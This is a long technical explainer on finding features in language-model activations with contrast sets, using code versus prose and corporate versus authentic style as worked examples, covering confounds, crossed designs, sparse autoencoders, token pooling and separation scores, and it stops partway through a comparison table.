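# Finding the features that separate two kinds of text inside a language model: code against prose, and corporate style against authentic style

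## What does it mean to probe a model with two contrasting sets of text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To learn how a model represents a distinction, such as that between computer code and ordinary prose, researchers can run a group of texts from each side through it and look for activations that are high on one group and low on the other. The two groups together form a contrast set. Two texts with the same content, one from each side, form a matched pair.

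Researchers call this procedure contrastive feature selection, linear probing, difference in means or steering vectors, depending on what they compute from the two groups of text. "Binary contrast probing" describes the procedure but is not a standard name.

Code against prose is the easier of two cases that go well together. An invented matched pair:

- `def total(prices): return sum(prices)`
- "This function takes a list of prices and returns their sum."

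The harder case is corporate style against authentic style, meaning roughly the guarded, impersonal manner of company announcements against writing that reads as one particular person's voice. Here a company's layoff notice might stand beside a message from someone who works there:

- "As part of an ongoing realignment of resources, approximately 200 roles will be impacted."
- "They laid off two hundred of us today. I have no idea what to tell my team."

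The Python line has plain surface marks: the keyword `def`, the parentheses and the colon. A Python parser accepts it and rejects the English sentence, so apart from oddities like pseudocode, it is clear which category a text belongs to. Corporate style has few marks of that kind. "Realignment" and "impacted" are cues, surface marks that usually accompany a category but don't define it. A press officer can write in corporate style without either word, and the employee could use both as a bitter joke. The styles differ partly in register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as legal, academic, business or conversational. But register doesn't determine whether a text is authentic, so each study has to specify its own criterion. The two layoff texts also differ in more than style, since the employee writes in the first person, is upset, and mentions a team that the notice leaves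 out.

The labels for code and prose are nearly certain, which makes this pair a good check that the method works at all, but a detector for parentheses might score almost as well as a detector for code. That problem is less of a concern with corporate and authentic style, but there is much more reason to doubt what the labels mean.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's position to another's, and the multilayer perceptron works on each position separately.

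*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how the layers fit together. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer updates. A layer "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a result. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

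The comparison has to go layer by layer because a token's vector changes as the model processes it. Before the first layer, the token "return" has the same vector in a Python function as in a letter about a tax return, apart from any position information. The information that distinguishes the two uses has to come from the surrounding tokens, through attention, and it may become easy to read only after several layers. A plot of how well the two sets of text separate at each layer is called a layer profile.

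Researchers look for directions in the residual stream rather than studying its individual coordinates, because there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and have a model that behaves exactly as before.

### Features as directions

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the text. The word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and declined to commit themselves to any of them. They were more confident about the geometry: if $\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2, \dots$ are the directions for different features, the activation vector is a weighted sum

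$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

where each weight $a_i$ gives how strongly that feature is present. At a token inside the Python function above, the weight on a direction for code might be large, the weight on one for money small, and the weight on one for football zero. The property itself can be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from the weights to the vector is linear.

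The idea that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. One argument for it is that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a later layer can pick out a direction with a single multiplication. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction because rescaling doesn't preserve its length. The paper also cites repeated findings that a single vector can predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and that shifting the model's activations along that vector changes the corresponding behaviour.

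A model can also hold more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because high-dimensional spaces have room for many almost perpendicular directions, and features interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are active at once. A direction for code will therefore overlap a little with directions for unrelated features, and will activate weakly on some text that has nothing to do with code.

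In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. Many examples support the weak form, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and found that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. They want every claim that a feature is represented linearly to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the set of test texts. So a direction for corporate style found in a middle layer of one model is evidence about that model at that layer, on the texts tested.

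### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations without changing the model. It computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector. Training on labelled examples sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the result is, for example, positive for code and negative for prose. A text yields one vector per token, so a probe for whole texts must combine them. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns classifiers for Google's Gemini models, averages the scores of all the tokens. The difference in means is an even simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for one kind of text from the average for the other and uses the resulting vector as the direction $\mathbf{w}$.

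These methods can give different directions because they serve different purposes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between a direction that separates the two sides and a direction along which a text's representation must move for the model to treat the text as belonging to the other side. If the two sides differ in a component that also varies a lot within each side, the second direction has to include it, but a direction used only for classification can leave it out.

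What a probe finds also depends on how the researcher defines the two sides. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing white stones from black ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. So a weak result for corporate against authentic style might mean that the model has no direction for that distinction, or that it represents a similar distinction with a different boundary. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) makes this dependence a design principle, in which the researcher specifies the feature by controlling what differs within the contrast. For example, a context in which "she" and "he" are the two possible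 next words picks out gender.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without any labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and each unit in that dictionary also counts as a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE works in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for every feature $i$ and sets negative values to zero:

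$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features' directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training rewards a close match between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ and penalises total feature activation, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, while the average token activated fewer than 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary could miss as much as 35%. About 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

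Researchers don't specify which features an SAE should find, so a person or another model usually labels them afterwards by reading the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. With a contrast set, the researcher starts with a distinction, runs both groups of texts through the model and the SAE, gives every feature a separation score for how well it distinguishes the two groups, and examines the highest-scoring features. Doing this across a whole model requires an SAE at each layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) supplied these for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in a collection of more than 400 SAEs.

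A search for code features is likely to find many. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found that a large number concerned programming, probably because the training data contained so much of it. Failing to find a "corporate style" feature, however, would not show that the model lacks information about that style. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that an SAE can split one concept across several features or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one.

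### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and linguists and computer scientists then used probes to study what models encode about grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the worry that a powerful enough probe might learn the task by itself, from surface patterns or by memorising its training set. Hewitt and Liang responded in 2019 with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If a probe does nearly as well on those as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the model encodes.

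The contrastive approach goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of this type but under 30% on a larger benchmark. By 2023 Turner and colleagues were adding contrastive vectors to the activations of language models to shift the sentiment of their output, a technique now known as steering.

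Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, reached language models at about the same time. Researchers applied SAEs to very small transformers in 2023, and the work on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 followed in 2024. During 2025, using contrast sets to pick features out of an SAE's dictionary became a common way to study reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which is to compare written-out reasoning with direct answers and call the features that differ most between them reasoning features.

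### Difference, representation and use

Probing a model with two contrasting sets of text conflates three claims that need separate evidence. A contrast can support a claim of difference (some activations are higher on one set than on the other), a claim of representation (a particular feature responds to the distinction itself), or a claim of use (the model's output depends on that feature).

Almost any two sets of text will differ somewhere in a vector with thousands of dimensions, and with millions of SAE features to choose from, some will separate the sets well. A feature that fires on the layoff notice but not on the employee's message doesn't necessarily represent corporate style. If it did, it should also fire on a stiff announcement about parental leave, and not on a blunt, personal account of a quarterly budget. Ma and colleagues explain how a feature can be misidentified this way.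 Written-out reasoning contains words like "Wait", "But" and "Let" far more often than direct answers do, so a feature for those words will look like a feature for reasoning. When they inserted a few such words into text that contained no reasoning, many of the features they had selected fired. They also observe that researchers have mostly shown SAE features to be interpretable on easily identifiable textual patterns, a description that fits code much better than it fits a style.

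*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can show that activations contain information about a property, but not that the model depends on it. A layer may write information to the residual stream that no later layer reads for the task at hand. Templeton and colleagues tested representation and use separately, calling them specificity and influence on behaviour. Almost all the passages that most strongly activated their best-known feature mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence that the feature represents the bridge. They also found that turning the feature up made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge, evidence that the direction can affect the output.

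A feature that can affect a model's output when researchers edit it may not do so in ordinary operation. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature may predict sentiment, steer sentiment, or mediate the model's own judgement of sentiment, and that each role needs its own test. They cite a case from 2024 in which an edit to the activations changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive until the researchers intervened. Researchers can also make the opposite error and overlook a feature that the model does use, because removing it may leave the output unchanged if the model has redundant pathways.

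## How should the two sets be built so that they differ in one thing?

A researcher who compares 500 Python files with 500 newspaper articles will find many features that respond to one set and not the other. Few of those features need have anything to do with code as such, because the files differ from the articles in several other ways:

- Punctuation: brackets, colons, underscores and equals signs are far more common in code.
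- Layout: code has indentation and many short lines.
- Rare tokens: names such as `idx` and `df` seldom appear in a newspaper.
- Length: a program can be ten tokens long or ten thousand.
- Topic: programs deal with lists, files and payments, newspapers with elections and football.

A confound is a property other than the target that also differs between the sets. Length and topic are fairly easy to equalise, but brackets and indentation are harder because Python needs them. The prose set can instead include text with similar punctuation and layout, such as bibliographies, which have many brackets, and poems, which have short lines.

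Length matters even if the researcher averages activations over all the tokens in a text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features in the Gemma Scope SAEs that encode positional information, so ten-token snippets and 400-token articles could differ in these features whatever they were about. Padding short texts with filler tokens can cause a different error. The blog post *a black box made less opaque part 1*, a study of GPT-2 small, at first included the padding in its averages, which diluted them and hid features that stood out after the correction.

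The confounds of corporate style are harder to see. Company announcements tend to be about earnings, appointments and reorganisations, and they are often longer, more formal and more upbeat than a message to a friend. The samples in the same blog post differ in topic as well as formality. The formal ones include "Pursuant to Article 12, Section 3 of the aforementioned statute", and the conversational ones include "My cat keeps knocking things off the table". A feature for law would separate those two sentences just as well as a feature for formality would. The follow-up, *a black box made less opaque part 2*, used matched texts, including Python as code and as pseudocode, and most of the features selected on the earlier samples barely responded to them.

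It also matters whether a person or a model wrote each text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that an AI writing assistant with no information about the user's style often fell back on phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". If people wrote the authentic texts and a model wrote many of the corporate ones, a feature for machine authorship will look like a feature for corporate style. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports an extreme case. After ten rounds of training GPT-2 on its own output, hedging had risen by 44% and discourse markers had more than doubled, while exclamation marks had fallen to 1% of their starting frequency and question marks to 8%. Ordinary model output won't be that distorted, but a researcher might take questions and exclamations as signs of a personal voice.

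### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove topic as a confound. Serbian is an unusually clean case because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) transliterated 300 sentences, which changed the script but not the language, wording or meaning. In Gemma 3 27B, on average 73% of the SAE features active on either version were active on both (a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.73). Any difference in active features must come from the script or from how the tokenizer splits it.

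Style rarely allows a swap like that. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) use the term "content pollution" for cases where the content of a pair doesn't quite match, so the difference vector encodes some meaning along with the style. With corporate style, some mismatch is unavoidable, because a guarded announcement is guarded partly by what it leaves out, such as who made the decision. Adding the missing facts makes the text less corporate, and removing them from the personal version makes that version less personal.

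The two sets can also be matched too closely. The first prompts in *multiple independent semantic axes in gemma 3 270m* had the form "Immigration is" and "Limestone is", and their activations were too similar because the shared frame affected them more than the subject did. With longer prompts, still balanced in structure and length, the content showed more clearly in the activations.

### A crossed design for code

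A crossed design combines every value of one property with every value of another, so that neither property can be a proxy for the other. The invented texts below cross two tasks with three forms.

| | Sort a list | Bill a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `def order(names): return sorted(names)` | `def bill(hours, rate): return hours * rate` |
| Pseudocode | define order with names, give back names from A to Z | define bill with hours and rate, give back hours times rate |
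| English | Put the names on the list in alphabetical order. | Charge the customer for the hours worked at the hourly rate. |

Comparing Python with English within a column holds the task fixed but leaves every difference between the two forms. Pseudocode keeps the named variables and program-like steps but drops most of the symbols, so comparing Python with pseudocode isolates Python's notation and strict grammar. Comparing pseudocode with English isolates the program-like way of setting out a task. Comparing the two columns within a row isolates the task.

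The design also allows a check on whether a feature's response to code depends on the task. Let $m$ be a feature's mean activation on the texts in one cell. The average effect of Python over English is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{\text{sort,Py}} - m_{\text{sort,En}}) + (m_{\text{bill,Py}} - m_{\text{bill,En}})\big]$$

and the interaction, which is how much that effect changes from one task to the other, is

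$$I = (m_{\text{sort,Py}} - m_{\text{sort,En}}) - (m_{\text{bill,Py}} - m_{\text{bill,En}}).$$

Here is how three imaginary features would come out:

| Feature responds to | Python, sort | Python, bill | English, sort | English, bill | $E$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Sorting, in any form | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The token `sorted` | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

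If the two sets are built carelessly, all the Python might be about sorting and all the English about billing. The differences would then be 7 for the code feature, 6 for the sorting feature and 8 for the `sorted` feature, so the feature for a single word would rank first. The crossed design gives the sorting feature a score of zero, and the `sorted` feature can be identified by its large interaction.

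This design doesn't expose a feature for `def` or `return`, because both Python cells contain them. To expose one, the researcher needs many more than two tasks and more varied code, including loops, class definitions and other programming languages.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in people. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned programmers while they predicted the output of short Python programs or of English descriptions of the same problems. Predicting a program's output involves both interpreting the code and working out the answer, but only the interpreting is specific to code. Subtracting the brain response to the English version removes much of the response that comes from working out the answer. The researchers crossed two types of problem (arithmetic and string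 manipulation) with three program structures (plain sequences, `for` loops and `if` statements) so they could check that no single type or structure drove the result. Each participant saw only one version of any problem. A language model with fixed weights keeps no memory between separate runs, so it can be given both versions, and every text can be paired with its exact counterpart.

Ivanova and colleagues also replaced the English variable names in half the Python problems with Japanese translations, to check whether familiar words in the code were causing activity in the brain's language areas. They found no effect. The same swap is easy to make in a language model's inputs, but it replaces familiar words with rarer tokens, which brings back one of the confounds listed above.

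Real code can also be compared with scrambled code. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* contrasted real functions with "fake code", which Ivanova and colleagues describe as scrambled. They point out that for human readers this contrast is broader than their own, because it includes solving the problem as well as reading the code. For a language model, scrambling is useful because it can destroy the program while keeping the same brackets and keywords in both sets. A feature that responds equally to real and scrambled Python is probably responding to the tokens rather than the program.

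### A crossed design for style

For corporate and personal voice, the equivalent is to cross voice with event:

| | Corporate voice | Personal voice |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | The company will reduce its workforce by 200 roles, effective Friday. | We're letting 200 people go on Friday. |
| Product delay | The company has revised its release date from January to March. | It won't be ready in January. We're aiming for March now. |

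The facts match within each row, and neither side adds feelings that the other lacks. As a result, the right-hand column is plain and casual but doesn't sound like a particular person, because much of a person's voice lies in what they choose to mention. I would be wary of relying on tight pairs alone. A second, looser set of real announcements and messages can help test whether a feature from the tight pairs still responds to natural text. Both events here are bad news, so the design also needs a happy one, such as a record year, to check that the contrast works when the mood changes.

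Even then, the corporate text in every row is more formal than the personal one, and adding more events won't change that. Two extra texts break the usual pairing of formal with corporate and informal with sincere. One is a court judgment, which is formal but not corporate: "This court dismisses the appeal. The tribunal made no error of law." The other is a chatty advertisement, which is informal but not sincere: "Okay, we're a bit obsessed with these socks. You will be too!" The table shows the expected responses of four candidate features.

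| Text | Formality | Corporate manner | Company as speaker | Sincere personal voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate announcement | high | high | high | low |
| Personal message | low | low | low | high |
| Court judgment | high | low | low | low |
| Chatty advertisement | low | low | high | low |

With only the first two rows, all four features separate the sets perfectly. Adding the judgment separates formality from corporate manner, and adding the advertisement separates corporate manner from simply being written by a company. The advertisement also shows whether a supposed sincerity feature actually tracks informality. A fuller set would include something formal and sincere, such as a stiffly worded letter of condolence.

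The advertisement is still a difficult example because someone who really was obsessed with the socks could write nearly the same sentence to a friend. A model can estimate sincerity from the wording and context, but these don't determine it, because sincerity depends on what the writer felt.

### What counts as authentic?

Sincerity isn't visible in the text, so "authentic" needs a working definition that someone can apply before running the model. Every candidate definition includes some texts that a reader might want to exclude.

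The most objective way to label a text authentic is by known authorship, counting it as authentic if an identifiable person wrote it on their own behalf. But people write plenty of corporate prose under their own names, and a press office may have written a chief executive's personal letter. If a language model writes the other side of the contrast, the two sets differ in both human authorship and personal voice. This happens in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), which subtracts activations on model-generated answers from activations on a user's own text. It is better to take both sides from the same people, for instance an employee's press releases and that employee's messages to friends.

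If authenticity is defined by human ratings, any text that sounds genuine to readers counts as authentic. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes first-person pronouns as a heuristic readers use to recognize human-written text, and bans them in its rules for making a model sound less like a person. Such cues are just as easy to add. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for rewriting replies call for contractions, caring language and "genuine warmth", and a rater could well accept the result as authentic. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) credits a chatbot with stylistic authenticity for its emojis, slang and use of "bro", which is reasonable when the person it imitates writes that way but would exclude every reserved writer if used as a general criterion.

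The writer can do the rating instead. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants chose between workplace replies that drew on different information about them. One participant rejected an attempt at a personal reply with "this isn't my voice", which is evidence no outside reader could provide. But people can also choose corporate replies for themselves. Another participant described a choice as the "corporate thing to do", and the paper suggests that neutral, generic phrasing was sufficient and safer in some scenarios.

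The easiest definition of authentic style to apply is the absence of stock phrases, which a program can check against a list. This definition includes the court judgment, a weather report and an instruction manual, but excludes a person making fun of "synergy". It is also circular, because if the list decides the labels, a feature that detects the listed phrases will separate the sets almost perfectly, and the contrast can't show whether the model represents anything beyond those phrases.

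"Corporate" also needs a definition, because it can refer to the source of a text (a company published it) or to its manner (impersonal, jargon-laden and guarded). The chatty advertisement is corporate only by source. I think manner is the better choice for the style contrast, with known authorship on the authentic side and ratings as a check. A different definition would probably select different features.

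### The same words from two speakers

All of these designs compare different texts. Contrastive teacher forcing keeps the text identical and changes what the researcher tells the model about who is speaking. In the usual method, which *Persona Matters* (2026) follows, researchers write two opposing system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and have a model answer the same 20 questions under each. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the trait clearly enough, and the researchers take the difference in means between the two remaining sets. These sets contain different words, so the difference vector mixes the speaker's character with what the speaker said.

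Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removes the second part. The procedure, applied to the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has three steps:

1. The model writes one response to a question under a neutral system prompt that names no speaker.
2. The researcher runs the model on that response twice, after two different system prompts. One describes a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, the other a writer who gives cautious and helpful guidance. The researcher supplies the response tokens instead of letting the model choose them, which is what "teacher forcing" means, and a program checks that the tokens are identical in both runs.
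3. At each layer $\ell$ in the middle half of the model (24 of its 48 layers), the researcher averages the residual stream over the response tokens and subtracts:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{p,\ell} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_{p,\ell} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_{p,\ell}$$

Here $p$ is the pair of prompts, and the plus and minus signs mark the two runs.

For corporate style, both sets might contain the response "The release moves from January to March", in one set after a prompt describing a company spokesperson and in the other after a prompt describing an engineer writing to a friend. Because the response's topic, wording and length are the same, any difference in how the model processes it comes from the description.

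The two system prompts still contain different words and can have different lengths. Nadaf records the gap in length and doesn't claim to have matched the prompts in every respect. Through attention, the vector might partly encode that the word "company" appeared in the prompt. Nadaf also stresses that the construction doesn't show the model would act on the description; that requires an intervention. For style, the researcher has also told the model who is speaking, so the model hasn't had to recognise corporate style from the writing. The researcher still has to check that a feature found this way responds to real announcements without such a prompt.

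The descriptions need variety too. In an earlier version, Nadaf used a single formal-versus-casual pair of prompts for style in all four subject areas. The style directions were nearly identical across areas, largely because the prompts were so similar. The later version uses 12 pairs per area, including terse versus florid.

Several other methods hold the text fixed, or nearly so:

- *AntiPaSTO* (2026) stops before the model answers. Its prompts differ in one persona phrase, such as "You are honest" against "You are dishonest", and it compares activations at the final token of the prompt. The two representations are about 95% shared.
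- Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, use multiple-choice questions in which only the final answer letter changes. They then discard SAE features that are active on both sides. This removes what the sides have in common, but a confound that differs between them will survive.
- Wang and colleagues run the same text through a model with and without a small set of extra weights trained on one style. The training texts don't have to be matched. If all the formal ones were about law, though, I would expect the extra weights to pick up some law, even with training that rewards separating the styles.

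### Texts written by a language model

Writing matched pairs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often have a language model write them. The model may produce its own stereotype of the category. A prompt for a corporate announcement may produce more jargon per sentence than real companies use, and a prompt for an authentic message may produce "honestly", a contraction and a small confession every time. If the same model is then the one being studied, the features that separate the sets may represent its stereotypes and be poor evidence of how it processes real text.

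Some instructions encourage this. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a prompt template for pairs of answers under 100 tokens that should be as close as possible in length and wording. The template also requires the positive answer to demonstrate the concept "clearly and unmistakably". This produces a strong contrast, but many real announcements are only mildly corporate. Filtering by a model judge, as in the persona recipe above, can have the same effect by discarding borderline examples.

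A stereotype can also leave out features that real writers use. *Back in Style* (2026) compares models given only a persona archetype with models given explicit definitions of its style features. Under the archetype, OpenAI's models used no online acronyms, and three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, used capitals for emphasis in the opposite way to the specification. Explicit definitions corrected this, raising the score for acronyms by as much as 0.838 on a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Explicit instructions therefore give better coverage, but the researcher's list of features then defines the style.

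If a model writes only one of the two sets, authorship is again confounded with style. A researcher can avoid this by collecting announcements and messages written by people, then having a model rewrite each in the other style. Each style then has both human-written and model-written examples, and the researcher can use the human originals to test whether a feature responds to style when no model has changed the wording.

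## How are the two sets turned into a ranking of features at each layer?

Suppose a researcher has 200 Python functions and 200 English descriptions of them. To rank SAE features, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run each text through the model and save every token's residual stream vector at every layer.
2. Choose a layer and encode each token's vector with the SAE trained on that layer. Every token now has one activation per feature.
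3. Drop the tokens that carry no text, meaning padding and the marker that opens each input.
4. Pool over the remaining tokens, usually by taking the maximum or the mean, so that each text has one number per feature.
5. Compute a separation score for every feature from its 400 pooled activations.
6. Sort the features by score and keep the top of the list for inspection. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100.
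7. Return to step 2 for the next layer.

The opening marker must be left out because it is the same in every text. If a feature fires strongly on it, maximum pooling can return that value for both sets and hide how the feature responds to the words. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with an ordinary probe trained to tell ChatGPT's text from human text. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the opening marker had the highest average score of any common token.

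### Pooling over tokens

Ma and colleagues take each feature's maximum activation over a text, so that one strong firing counts however long the text is and a repeated cue counts only once. The maximum still depends on length, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in about 10% of ten-token snippets and 98% of 400-token articles.

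The mean has a different weakness, which is that it dilutes features that fire on only a few tokens. An activation of 20 on one token of a 400-token article adds only 0.05 to the mean. Averaging therefore suits a property that runs through a whole text, as a guarded tone probably does, while the maximum suits a feature that fires once, for example on a function definition. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared the two on 35 binary tasks, some of which involved telling programming languages apart, and found the mean slightly better. But its texts were at most 128 tokens long, which limits the dilution.

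Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens helps with either method. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives another reason to do this: activations grow larger as the context gets longer, and a probe that isn't corrected for this can fail on texts of a different length.

Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use the last token alone instead of pooling, since attention can carry information from the whole text to that position. The results then depend heavily on which token comes last. In their set of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two fairly well while firing mainly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space.

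### Encoding before averaging

Averaging the residual stream over a text and running the SAE once gives a different answer from running it on every token, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. The single run would take much less compute. The table shows one feature in two invented texts of two tokens each. The token columns give the encoder's value before it sets negatives to zero.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Encode, then average | Average, then encode |
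|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 | −6 | (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 | max(0, −1) = 0 |
| Text B | −1 | −1 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 |

The feature fires on the first token of text A and nowhere in text B. Averaging the vectors before encoding them gives zero for both texts, which hides this difference. With an encoder of this kind, averaging first can lower a feature's result but never raise it. The averaged vector is also unlike the single-token vectors on which researchers normally train SAEs.

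An SAE trained on averages avoids that mismatch. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the mean activation of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with token-level SAEs, whose activations they averaged after encoding. They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and excluded any that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain from their count of features that responded to a stable concept. These made up 34.8% of the sample for an SAE trained on chunk averages and 17.2% for a standard token-level one. When they removed the cue words from passages where the reasoning backtracks, the chunk SAE still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. SAEs trained on chunk averages may therefore be better suited to detecting style, because a style seldom shows in a single token.

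### Separation scores

The simplest score is the difference between a feature's mean activation on code and its mean on prose. Features differ widely in scale, so Cohen's $d$ divides that difference by the spread within the two sides:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,C} - \bar a_i^{\,P}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_C-1)(s_i^{C})^2 + (n_P-1)(s_i^{P})^2}{n_C+n_P-2}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,C}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,P}$ are the mean pooled activations of feature $i$ on code and prose, $s_i^C$ and $s_i^P$ are the standard deviations, and $n_C$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of texts. A $d$ of 2 means the two means are two standard deviations apart.

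AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen code text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen prose text, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_i = \frac{1}{n_C n_P}\Big(\#\{\text{pairs where code is higher}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{\text{ties}\}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that every code text scores above every prose text, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every prose text scores above every code text. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for finding features in genetic sequences, ranks features by their distance from 0.5, which finds features that indicate either kind of text. This measure misses a feature that is moderately active on all code but either inactive or very active on prose.

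The ratio of activation frequencies divides the share of code texts on which a feature fires by the share of prose texts on which it fires, ignoring how strongly it fires. This favors rare features. A feature that fires on 2% of code and 0.1% of prose has a ratio of 20, while one that fires on 95% of code and 10% of prose has a ratio of only 9.5. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) subtracts the frequencies instead, which gives these features differences of 1.9 and 85 percentage points and reverses their order. The paper tests this on answers that a model wrote to the same questions in different tones. The top feature for a casual tone was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", but the top one for an imaginative tone concerned groups gathering to tell stories, which is a topic rather than a tone.

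Finally, a researcher can choose a threshold and count the texts in each set whose pooled activation exceeds it. The count is easy to explain and ignores weak activations that may mean little, but it depends on the threshold chosen.

The scores can disagree completely. The example below uses three invented features on five code texts and five prose texts, with a threshold of 4 for the count. The frequency ratio adds 0.5 to each count to avoid division by zero.

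| | Code | Prose | Mean difference | $d$ | AUROC | Frequency ratio | Texts above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 and 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 and 0 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11 | 0 and 0 |

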